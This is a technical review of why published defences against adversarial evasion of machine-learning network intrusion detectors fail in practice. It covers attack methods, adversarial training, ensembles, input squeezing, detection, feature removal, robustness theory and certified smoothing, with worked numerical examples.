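# Why defences against adversarial evasion of intrusion detection systems fail in practice

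## Learned intrusion detection and how it is evaded

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that watches the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks malicious. Older systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. Many newer ones use a model trained on recorded traffic to tell attacks from ordinary activity. An intruder can sometimes alter an attack so that it still works but the model classifies it as benign. Researchers call this evasion.

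Researchers have published many defences against evasion, and some score close to perfectly in the papers that introduce them, but the scores often drop when the conditions change. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested adversarial training, a defence that trains detectors on altered attack records with their correct labels. The trained detectors passed as benign 3% of further records altered with a method called FGSM, 5% of those altered with a related method, PGD, and 44% of those altered with ZOO.

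Alatawi's strongest defence, which combined adversarial training with an ensemble of decision trees, let through 3% of adversarial examples on average. The rate was zero for seven of the eight attack methods in the study and 27% for the eighth, ZOO. A lack of ZOO examples in training probably does not explain the difference, because the training data seem to have included examples from all eight methods.

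Those figures are direct evidence because the models tested had a defence. Other evidence is indirect because it comes from detectors without one. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) trained a standard detector on traffic from one network. On further traffic from that network, it scored about 0.997 on F1, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1. On traffic from a second network, it scored between 0.03 and 0.81, depending on which data fields the model could use. The test involved no attempts at evasion, but a defence built on such a model probably inherits the problem.

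Other uses of machine learning have the same problem. In its taxonomy of attacks on learned models, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a history of defences that researchers tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks later broke.

### From a connection to an alert

Suppose an intruder who already controls one machine in a company starts probing a server. A router on the way forwards copies of the machine's packets to the detection system, where a program condenses the exchange into a summary called a flow, which records the machines, ports and protocol involved, the duration, and the number of packets and bytes in each direction. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flow with 321 bytes in six packets going one way and 451 bytes in nine packets coming back. The model uses numbers like these to classify the flow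 as benign or malicious. If it classifies the flow as malicious, an alert appears on a console, and a security analyst decides what to do about it.

The intruder acts only in the first step, sending packets from the machine, and has no access to the router, the flow records or the model.

A flow record does not include the content of the exchange. El Mahdaouy and Oualil (2026) also point out, in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, that many learned detectors treat each flow as an independent sample. A thousand failed log-ins can therefore reach the model as a thousand unrelated short flows.

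A signature-based detection system looks for patterns taken from earlier attacks. It raises few false alarms, but *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) notes that it misses attacks nobody has catalogued and that its patterns go out of date quickly. A classifier is trained on recorded flows labelled benign or malicious, and learns which combinations of numbers go with each label. An anomaly detector learns from normal traffic alone and raises an alert when traffic departs from it. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it. After training on normal traffic, it rebuilds normal records well and strange ones badly, so a large error signals a possible attack.

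Anomaly detectors can catch new kinds of attack, but they raise more false alarms. Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024), in *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*, warn that false alarms wear analysts out and reduce their trust in the system. The term "anomaly-based" is also used inconsistently. Alatawi applies it to learned detection in general, although the fifteen models in that study are classifiers trained on labelled attacks.

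Accounts differ on how widely learned detectors are used. Verkerken and colleagues write that security operations centres increasingly rely on machine learning. The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that neural networks see very limited practical use because they are fragile, both under deliberate attack and when traffic changes on its own. Both accounts can be true, since machine learning also includes decision trees and other models much simpler than neural networks.

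### Hits, misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical case, a detector examines 10,000 flows, 100 of which belong to attacks. The attacker then sends altered versions of those 100.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign flows | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Altered attack flows | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attack flows that trigger an alert, here 95 of 100, or 95%. The false alarm rate is the share of benign flows that trigger an alert, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The attack success rate is the share of altered attack flows that the detector classifies as benign, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The alteration may not have caused all 40 misses, since the detector had already missed five of the original flows.

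Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, flatters this detector. On the first two rows it comes to just under 99%, and a detector that never raised an alert would score exactly 99%. F1 is harder to fool because it combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alerts that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Only 95 of the 194 alerts in the first two rows are correct, so precision is 49% and F1 is 0.65.

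Even F1 can be misleading, because a detector that raised an alert on everything would score 0.67 on a test set made half of attacks. Atif and Ali used balanced test sets to evaluate a language model they had adapted for intrusion detection. It raised alerts on 78% of the benign flows from an unfamiliar network, which made it barely better than chance, but its F1 was still moderate. Raising an alert on everything would also reduce the attack success rate to zero, so a low attack success rate means little without the false alarm rate.

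### Adversarial examples

Write x for the list of numbers that describes one malicious flow and f for the model, so that f(x) = malicious. An adversarial example is a second list x′ such that

x′ = x + δ, where δ ∈ S and f(x′) = benign.

Here δ (delta) is the change, with one number for each field, and S is the perturbation set, the collection of changes under consideration. Commonly, every field is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and S contains all changes that move no field by more than a small amount ε. Other choices of S limit the overall size of the change or the number of fields it alters. The choice matters because a defence designed for one perturbation set is not guaranteed to work against changes outside it.

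Researchers were fooling spam filters with altered emails by 2004, but the term "adversarial example" comes from 2013 work on images, as Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. In images, a small δ stands for a change that a person would not notice. People do not look at flow records the way they look at images, and Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* that distance measures based on human perception have little use in intrusion detection. An intruder must instead keep the altered attack working and keep the values in the flow record consistent with traffic that could exist.

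### Why traffic is not like an image

The fields of a traffic record depend on one another, unlike the pixels of an image, which can each be changed separately. If a record covers ten connections with an average of 500 bytes each, the total must be 5,000 bytes. Someone who lowers the total to 2,000 without changing the other two numbers has described traffic that no machine could send. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) requires every adversarial example to respect such dependencies, so when the number of connections rises, the totals and averages must be updated to match, and sometimes the minimum and maximum too.

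Many fields in a traffic record depend on one another. *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives the example of duration and transfer rate, where sending the same number of bytes in less time raises the rate. Protocols add further constraints. For example, a record of a non-TCP exchange cannot contain TCP flags. Some fields, such as round-trip time, are largely outside the intruder's control.

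Researchers distinguish the feature space, the numbers that the model receives, from the problem space, the real actions and traffic from which those numbers come. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write the link as a function φ that turns a real object z into its features, x = φ(z). An attacker in the problem space can change x only by changing z. In general φ has no inverse, so a researcher who finds features x′ that might evade the model cannot simply work out what traffic would produce them, and no such traffic may exist.

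Sheatsley and colleagues found, on two public datasets, that altered records could obey these rules and still evade detection. More than 95% of the records were misclassified, as were about half when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen fields. However, the researchers inferred the rules from which values occur together in the data, and a record that obeys such rules is still not traffic that someone has sent.

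Alatawi's adversarial examples exist only in the feature space. Alatawi presents the study as a test of the models' sensitivity and does not address whether anyone could produce traffic with those features, so neither the 3% nor the 44% is the rate at which real intrusions would get through.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. Few intruders know this much, but according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and works from its responses, indirect signs or a substitute model. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which fields the model uses but not what it has learned about them. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

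The substitute model is called a surrogate. The attacker can inspect it freely and uses it to prepare adversarial examples before trying them on the real target. Examples that fool the surrogate often fool the target too, a tendency known as transfer. One likely reason, according to NIST, is that models that learn the same task tend to draw the line between classes in overlapping places.

Alatawi used transfer attacks throughout, generating every example on one small neural network, the surrogate, and then trying the examples on fourteen other models. The three methods that transferred best had median success rates between 82% and 88% across undefended models. Alatawi later tested the defended models with examples from the same surrogate. The low success rates for FGSM and PGD therefore apply to an attacker who has made no attempt to get around the defence.

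### The usual test methods

Most studies draw on the same small set of published methods for making adversarial examples. Several of these methods use the model's gradient, which measures how the model's error changes as each input number changes.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one step in the direction that raises the model's error.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps and returns to the perturbation set after each.
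- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that alters the verdict, under a chosen measure of size.
- DeepFool estimates the shortest way across the boundary between two verdicts.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) concentrates on the few fields with the most influence.
- Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient from the model's output scores, without access to its parameters.
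- HopSkipJump uses only the model's final verdicts.

Alatawi's eight methods are these seven, with Carlini-Wagner counted twice under two measures of perturbation size. Alatawi also trained a second model to identify the method behind each adversarial example, and it identified ZOO's almost without error. ZOO's examples evidently carried a pattern that a model could learn, which makes it even odder that the best defended detector classified more than a quarter of them as normal traffic.

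A working network can differ from a published test in other ways besides a change of method. The attacker may know less than the researchers assumed, or may know about the defence and plan around it. The data may come from another network with different machines and patterns of use. Over time, both ordinary traffic and attacks also move away from what the model learned, a process called concept drift.

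## The main defences and what each assumes

A defender can change which data fields the system uses, modify the flow record before it reaches the model, change how the model is trained, or change how the outputs of several models are combined. Each defence depends on an assumption about the attacker or the traffic. Laboratory tests usually satisfy that assumption because the same researchers choose both the defence and the attack, so the results are close to a best case.

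### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters until its errors on recorded traffic are small. Adversarial training tries to keep the errors small even when someone alters the records in the most damaging way allowed. Roshan, Zafar and Ul Haque (2023), in *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System*, trace the standard version to Madry and colleagues, who framed it as a min-max problem:

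min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, x for a record and y for its correct label. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and E means the average over the training records. S is the perturbation set.

The inner step, the max, holds the parameters fixed and searches S, usually with PGD, for the change to each record that raises the loss most. The outer step, the min, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those altered records. The two steps alternate until training ends.

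Suppose a malicious flow has a scaled duration of 0.30, and S allows each field to move by up to 0.05. The inner step can try any duration from 0.25 to 0.35, and similar changes to the other fields, and keeps the combination that most increases the model's error. The outer step then trains the model to classify that combination as malicious. This procedure doesn't prepare the model for a duration of 0.60, which is outside the range S allows.

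Adversarial training generates new examples at every training step because each update moves the boundary between benign and malicious inputs, so examples that fooled the model before may no longer be hard for it to classify. This takes a lot of computation, as elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) note in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. If the inner search takes ten PGD steps, each model update needs about ten extra gradient calculations.

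Researchers also use the name "adversarial training" for a procedure that takes less computation. They generate one batch of adversarial examples against a finished model, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and train again. They do not generate new examples against the new model as it trains.

Roshan and colleagues retrained a small neural network on adversarial examples, using part of CICIDS-2017, a public dataset of labelled traffic. Before retraining, the network's accuracy was 98.5% on unaltered records and fell to between 57% and 67% under four attack methods. Retraining brought it back above 98% for FGSM, PGD and JSMA, but only to 72% for Carlini-Wagner. The procedure they describe uses the same examples for retraining and testing, so the high scores may reflect memorisation of those records. It also does not rerun the attacks against the retrained model. The Carlini-Wagner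 result is poor even though the network was retrained on the test examples.

*A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) provides a better baseline, with training and test examples counted separately. It used UNSW-NB15, a public dataset with nine categories of attack, and versions of ZOO and Carlini-Wagner that respect some of the constraints on traffic records. Against undefended models, ZOO succeeded 19.8% of the time and Carlini-Wagner 59.7%. After adversarial training, the rates were 0.8% and 3.9%. The training set had only 27,544 records, yet generating the 12,666 adversarial examples for training took about 40 minutes with ZOO and 44 minutes with Carlini-Wagner.

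Some defences can require much more training. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, describe a defence whose designers trained a neural network for 2,000 epochs to generate adversarial traffic records. Ennaji et al. criticise the defence's narrow evaluation, which covered only one attack method, ZOO.

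Adversarial training assumes that future changes will resemble those generated in training. An intruder's change may lie outside S, like the duration of 0.60, or inside S but missed by the search, since PGD finds a damaging change but not necessarily the worst one. Low training loss therefore does not prove that the model is safe, whereas a formal certificate proves that no change within a stated set can alter the verdict. One-off retraining also assumes that the attacker will keep using examples made for the old model. Continual retraining supplies fresher examples, but the defender still has to guess what kind of change comes next.

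### Ensembles

An ensemble sends each record to several models and combines their outputs. It can take the majority verdict or average the models' scores, and the two rules can disagree. If three models put the probability of an attack at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the majority verdict is benign, but the average is 0.57, which counts as malicious. Alternatively, a second-level model can learn from past traffic how much weight to give each model's output. This can work better than a fixed rule, but an attack may change which models are reliable.

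All three arrangements assume that the members make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of altered attack flows. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8% of those flows, because at least two detectors have to miss the same one. If they all miss the same flows, the vote still misses 10%, which is no better than a single detector.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, tested a vote among six models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another public dataset. The models were a decision tree, three larger tree-based models, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The ensemble's accuracy was 98.3% on unaltered traffic, 95.9% under the FGSM and PGD attacks, and 92.6% under Carlini-Wagner. An ensemble with adversarial training scored about the same against these three attacks, though the comparison depends heavily on the choice of attack.

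The differences between the ensemble's members probably helped. Ordinary decision trees have no gradient for FGSM and PGD to follow, so the adversarial examples had to come from another kind of model and transfer to the four tree-based members. FGSM and PGD were also limited to tiny changes, at most 0.02 of each field's standard deviation in the training data.

However, four tree-based models trained on the same records are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Alatawi's transfer results also suggest that models share mistakes, since examples made on one small neural network fooled most of a varied group of undefended models. An attacker who prepares examples on a tree-based surrogate might win four of the six votes.

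### Coarser and noisier inputs

Feature squeezing reduces the number of values a field can take before the model receives it. This removes some small changes but can magnify others. If a defender rounds every scaled field to the nearest tenth, a flow with a duration of 0.42 reaches the model as 0.4. If an intruder raises the duration to 0.44, the model still receives 0.4. If the intruder raises it to 0.46, the model receives 0.5, so a change of 0.04 becomes a change of 0.1.

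Noise augmentation adds small random changes to the training records, so that the model's verdict depends less on exact values. It is cheaper than adversarial training because it involves no search, but random changes are much weaker than chosen ones. Take a model that simply adds up 77 equally weighted fields. If an attacker moves every field by ε in the harmful direction, the total shifts by 77ε. If each field moves by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 9ε. A model can therefore cope well with noise and still fail against FGSM. (Adaptive Feature Poisoning, the defence that Ennaji and colleagues propose, also alters fields, but its purpose is to mislead an attacker who is probing the system.)

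Both methods assume that malicious changes are small and that the useful signal is coarse. This is reasonable for photographs, since a picture of a dog with fewer colours still shows a dog. It is much less safe for traffic, where elShehaby and Matrawy point out that changes can be far larger than in images. In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider image techniques such as reducing colour depth either inapplicable or ineffective for network traffic.

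The extreme case of squeezing is masking, which sets a field to a single value. elShehaby and Matrawy masked the fields that an intruder could most easily change, without retraining the model. On UNSW-NB15, the success rates of ZOO and Carlini-Wagner fell from 19.8% and 59.7% to zero, while F1 on unaltered traffic stayed above 0.99. They report no time overhead. The zeros are less impressive than they look, because an attack that changes only masked fields cannot affect the model's input.

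On MCFP, a collection of captured malware and benign traffic, masking lowered the F1 of a support vector machine from 0.99 to 0.44. The model detected only 31% of ordinary attacks, yet the attack success rate against it was still zero, because elShehaby and Matrawy count an attack as successful only if it changes a verdict that was initially correct. An intruder would usually not need to alter anything to evade this model. Recalibrating it raised its F1 on malicious traffic to 0.82, still well below the original score.

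### Detection, rejection and purification

A defender can also try to detect altered records without first working out their correct labels. MANDA, Wang and colleagues' system, combines two tests to screen records before they reach the intrusion detection model, and rejects those that appear adversarial.

MANDA's first test relies on the fact that an altered attack must still work, which tends to keep its record close to the cluster of malicious records even when the model classifies it as benign. The test estimates which cluster the record belongs to and treats a mismatch with the model's classification as suspicious. This is much like an ensemble of two models that raises a warning when they disagree, and it fails if an attacker can fool both.

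MANDA's second test adds a little noise to a record and checks whether the verdict changes. Many attack methods search for the smallest change that works, so their examples end up just across the boundary between malicious and benign. Noise often changes the verdict on an example that close to the boundary, but seldom on an ordinary record.

MANDA caught 98.4% of Carlini-Wagner examples on NSL-KDD, an older public dataset, and 98.5% on CICIDS, while wrongly rejecting 5% of unaltered records on each. Wang and colleagues describe Carlini-Wagner as the most powerful attack they tested, but MANDA may be well suited to detecting it, because the attack tends to leave its examples near the decision boundary. An intruder willing to make larger changes could move an example further into the region the model classifies as benign, where a little noise would not change the classification. The attacker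 in their tests knew everything about the intrusion detection model but could only query MANDA from outside.

A false positive rate of 5% is high for a busy network. Out of 10,000 unaltered flows, MANDA would reject about 500, which a person or another system must then handle. Olukola and Rahimi allowed 10% when they set the threshold for their detector of adversarial examples, which combines the disagreement among their six models, the uncertainty of the combined prediction, and the record's distance from normal traffic. Accuracy on unaltered traffic fell from 98.3% with the models' plain vote to 96.3% with the full system.

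The full system took 0.16 milliseconds per record, or about 6,200 records a second, on a server with a data-centre graphics processor. To save computation, Olukola and Rahimi added a quick first check that let 76.5% of records skip the more demanding calculations. This slowed the system to 0.20 milliseconds per record because sorting the records took more time than it saved. Debicha (2023), in *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, concludes that detecting adversarial examples is an efficient defence but makes the system more complex.

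Purification is meant to repair an altered record instead of rejecting it. A separate model removes the attacker's changes, and the intrusion detection model classifies the result. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. The purifier first adds enough noise to mask the attacker's changes, then removes noise step by step to produce a record more like those it was trained on. The method doesn't require retraining the intrusion detection model and, unlike a detector of adversarial examples trained on known attacks, often doesn't depend on a particular attack method.

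The defence must add enough noise to remove the attacker's changes without erasing the differences between malicious and benign traffic. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, compared diffusion settings to find those that improved robustness with the least harm to accuracy. The best setting may depend on the size of the attacker's changes, which a defender does not know in advance.

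Detection and purification can also work in two stages, where a detector picks out suspicious records and a denoiser repairs only those. Ordinary traffic avoids the extra processing and any damage from the repair, but an altered record that the detector misses never reaches the denoiser. *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Intrusion* (2023) describes another combination, in which a conventional machine-learning detector supplements a deep-learning detector and a detector of adversarial examples.

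All of these methods assume that an altered record carries a recognisable trace, such as a mismatch between its cluster and its predicted class, a position near the decision boundary, or an unusual combination of values. An intruder who imitates common benign traffic closely enough may leave none of these traces.

### Removing fields that an intruder can change

If an intruder can easily change a field, a defender can leave it out of the model or reduce its weight so that it cannot decide the verdict alone. Either way, the defender needs to know which fields are easy to change.

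elShehaby and Matrawy designed the Perturb-ability Score for this purpose. It rates each field from 0, for one that an intruder cannot change without breaking the attack or the connection, to 1, for one that is easy to change. The score combines five numbers:

- p₁ is 0 if the field identifies the protocol, an address, a port or a basic function of the connection, and 1 otherwise.
- p₂ reflects how many values the field can take. It is 0 for a field with one value and 0.5 for a field with two, and rises to 1 at 255 or more.
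- p₃ is 0.5 + 0.5/2ⁿ, where n is the number of other fields that are strongly correlated with this one.
- p₄ is 1 if the intruder can change the field directly or through one closely related field, 0.5 if only through several related fields, and 0 if not at all.
- p₅ is 0.5 if changing the field means altering the whole flow, as with an average, and 1 otherwise.

The score is their geometric mean:

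PS = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅)^(1/5)

A single zero makes the score zero, so a destination port scores 0 whatever its other properties. A hypothetical field might record the average size of the packets the intruder sends. It has many possible values and is correlated with two other fields. Its five numbers are 1, 1, 0.625, 1 and 0.5, which give a score of 0.79. elShehaby and Matrawy class fields at 0.87 or above as highly changeable, so this one falls in the middle group. By their count, 18 of the 47 fields in UNSW-NB15 are highly changeable and 25 score zero.

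They then trained models on the zero-scoring fields alone, after discarding a few that would not generalise, such as record identifiers. On UNSW-NB15, a neural network's F1 fell only from 0.956 to 0.954. They also tested the defence on MCFP against an existing attack that pads packets without any knowledge of the model. Without the defence, the attack's success rate reached 39% against the support vector machine and 38% against one of the neural networks, but the attack never succeeded against the other two models. With the defence, it failed against all four. Removing the fields before training did not reduce the support vector machine's F1 on MCFP, whereas masking them without retraining did.

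The defence adds no work when the detector is running and does not depend on a particular attack method, but it assumes that the remaining fields are enough to detect attacks. Those fields include details of addresses, ports and services, which can be closely tied to one network. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that models can learn to recognise particular address ranges instead of attacks, and they replaced each destination address with its geographic region to reduce this risk. But if most attacks in the training data come from or go to one country, a model may still learn to recognise that country instead of the attacks.

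The scores also assume that the intruder controls only one end of the connection. Fields describing the server's replies can score zero because the intruder is assumed to be unable to change them. In a botnet, the same people often run both the infected machine and the server that sends it commands, so they could change the traffic in both directions.

Removing too many fields can make a model easier to fool. The 2026 study by elShehaby and Matrawy varied the number of fields from 12 to 123 in about 2,200 experiments on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. It kept the fields most useful for classification, whether or not an intruder could change them. Attack success generally rose with the number of fields, but at some perturbation sizes models with 12 fields were easier to fool than models with 30, because with so few fields any change affects one that matters. The smallest network's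 F1 on unaltered traffic was also lower with 12 fields (0.960) than with 30 (0.995).

That small network, with 30 fields and no explicit defence, trained in about 8 seconds, while the deepest network with all 123 fields took 37 seconds even without adversarial training. When attackers made large changes, they succeeded less than 30% of the time against the small network and more than 50% of the time against deeper ones that had adversarial training. Because the networks also differ in depth and fields, these results don't show that adversarial training is the weaker defence. elShehaby and Matrawy also attribute part of the small network's resistance to its activation function, which makes gradients harder to follow but would not hinder an attacker who doesn't use them.

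| Defence | Assumption | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Future changes resemble those generated in training | A larger change, or a kind that the inner search did not find |
| One-off retraining | The attacker keeps using examples made for the old model | New examples made for the retrained model |
| Ensemble | The members make different mistakes | Examples that transfer to most of the members |
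| Feature squeezing and noise | Malicious changes are small and the useful signal is coarse | Large changes, or attacks that differ from benign traffic only in fine detail |
| Detect-and-reject | Altered records leave a recognisable trace | Records that closely imitate common benign traffic |
| Purification | The purifier can remove the change and keep the signs of an attack | A change too large for the chosen amount of noise |
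| Removing changeable fields | The remaining fields suffice and stay out of the intruder's reach | A network where those fields have different patterns, or an intruder who controls both ends |

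## What theory says about defences outside their design conditions

Suppose a detector uses two scaled fields, x₁ and x₂, and raises an alert when 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. A malicious record with the values (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.6. If an intruder can move each field by up to 0.1, lowering both by 0.1 reduces the score most, from 1.6 to 1.3. Any change within that limit therefore still triggers an alert.

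If the intruder lowers the first field by 0.4 instead, the record becomes (0.2, 0.4), which scores 0.8 and triggers no alert. The guarantee was correct, but it covered only changes within its perturbation set.

The shape of that set matters as well as its size. When each field can move by up to ε, the score falls by at most 3ε, so the alert is safe up to ε = 0.2. At that limit, the worst case moves the two fields by 0.4 in total and lowers the score to exactly 1. The successful evasion used the same total movement but applied all of it to the field with the larger weight. A guarantee against small changes to every field therefore may not cover one large change to a single field.

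### Two kinds of change at once

A defender could try to make one model robust to both kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this is impossible in a simple statistical model of the data. Each record has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label with probability p₀. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1, whose average is η in one class and −η in the other, where η = α/√d for some constant α. The sum of the weak features can predict the label well, even though each one alone predicts it poorly.

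With 100 weak features and α = 2, η is 0.2. The sum of the weak features averages 20 in one class and −20 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10, and its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.4 can move the sum by 40, which makes its sign wrong about 98% of the time. This attacker can't flip the strong feature, because turning +1 into −1 takes a change of 2. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 across all features can either flip the strong feature or move the sum by 2, which hardly affects its accuracy.

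Combining the features does not solve the problem. The first attacker can take a +1 record and make its weak features look like those of a −1 record. The second can take a −1 record and flip its strong feature. The altered records then follow the same distribution although their labels differ, so every classifier, averaged over the two attacks, is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

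The theorem holds only for this model. Tramèr and Boneh note that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so results about them may not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The theorem also lets the attacker alter records of both classes, whereas an intruder mainly alters malicious ones. With p₀ = 0.95 in the example above, a detector could raise an alert if either the strong feature or the sum indicated an attack. It would catch at least 95% of malicious records in which the intruder had altered only one of the two, but it would raise false alarms on about 7% of benign records, and an intruder who altered both would usually evade it.

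Tramèr and Boneh found a milder trade-off in experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They trained one model against small changes to every pixel and another against changes with a limited total size. Each model was tested against the attack it was trained on, and their accuracies were 71.0% and 66.2% respectively. Without a trade-off, a single model could therefore have reached 66.2% against whichever attack was worse for each image. A model trained on both attacks reached 61.1%. This was still a large improvement over the model trained only on small changes to every pixel, which reached 16.4% on the same test.

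Accuracy fell further when the attacker could combine different kinds of change. A model trained against pixel changes and against small rotations and shifts was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could blend them. These results are a reason to test combinations of changes as well as each change separately, although they come from photographs and don't show how large the trade-off is in flow records.

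### The extra data that robustness can need

Adversarial training can also fail because there are too few records to learn from. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres in d dimensions. They chose the amount of noise so that a single labelled record is enough to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1%. To keep the error that low when an attacker can move every feature by up to ε, the number of records n must satisfy roughly

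c ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed ε, the amount of data therefore grows almost in proportion to √d. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, however much computing power it uses.

A classifier learned from one record has very noisy weights. The noise mostly cancels out on ordinary records, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. The proof needs only one change for each class, and that change works against any classifier learned from the same records, which is a theoretical counterpart to attacks transferring between classifiers.

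The result depends heavily on the type of data. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need much more data to be robust, but rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one record is enough again. In experiments, a similar step greatly reduced the data needed for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained model fitted its CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was 47% under attack and about 87% without one.

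Traffic records contain both types of feature, such as TCP flags, which are either present or absent, and durations, which can take many values. Rounding would not help with a flag, because an intruder who sets it changes the field by its full range. The theorem also does not give the amount of traffic a defender needs. With 77 fields, √d is about nine, but the constants are unspecified and real traffic does not form two neat clouds. The theorem also assumes independent records, and a thousand near-identical flows from one flooding tool contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

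### Moving to another network

Even without an attacker, a detector can fail because the traffic is different. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper bound on this failure. Let S be the source distribution, where training takes place, and T the target distribution, where the detector will work. For any detector h in a chosen class of models,

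error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The distance d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The last term, λ (lambda), is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single model in the class can achieve. When the distance is estimated from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

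The derivation compares h with h\*, the model with the lowest joint error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which the two models disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

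If the source error is 0.3%, half the distance is 10% and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 12.3%. If half the distance is instead 90%, the bound rises to 92.3%, which gives the defender almost no assurance. The actual error might still be low, since a loose upper bound doesn't prove that a detector fails.

This theorem covers any two distributions, if the samples are independent and the class of models has limited complexity. A defender can roughly estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell the two networks' traffic apart. If the classifier does so easily, the distance is large.

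Estimating λ is harder because it requires labels from the new network. λ can be large when similar records have different meanings on the two networks. For example, a port scan may be routine work by the security team on one network and an intrusion on the other. If the available fields can't separate those cases, no detector in the class will do well on both networks, and more data from the first network will not help.

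The bound also counts every error equally, so it has the same weakness as accuracy when attacks are rare. It treats the target distribution as fixed, while an intruder can choose traffic in response to the detector. The theorem is consistent with the losses researchers have measured between datasets, but it does not predict their size.

### What certification proves

A certificate applies the reasoning of the two-field example to models too complex to check by hand. One common method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to each and takes the model's most frequent verdict. If one verdict wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original record can't overturn it. With ordinary Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the verdict is safe for changes up to a straight-line distance of

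R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower estimate of the winning verdict's share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.1 and p is 0.99, R is about 0.23.

The certificate applies to the smoothed detector, which takes the vote, and not to the original model. Since p comes from a sample, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. Most importantly, it proves that the verdict is stable but not that it is correct, so a detector can have a large certified region around an attack that it classifies as benign.

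*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to traffic. Fields such as duration and packet count behave differently, so BARS learns a different amount and shape of noise for each field. The researchers estimated p from 10,000 noisy copies of each record. They tested BARS on Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from autoencoders; CADE, which detects classes of traffic absent from training; and ACID, which sorts traffic into known classes. The table gives some of the certified radii, averaged over fields and records.

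| System and traffic | Ordinary smoothing | BARS |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, benign traffic in the SSDP flood dataset | 0.7815 | 1.3059 |
| Kitsune, benign traffic in the Mirai dataset | 0.1952 | 0.4213 |
| ACID, botnet | 0.3416 | 0.5111 |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | 0.1107 | 0.1513 |
| CADE, infiltration | 0.0941 | 0.2305 |
| CADE, Hulk denial-of-service attack | 0.0035 | 0.0133 |

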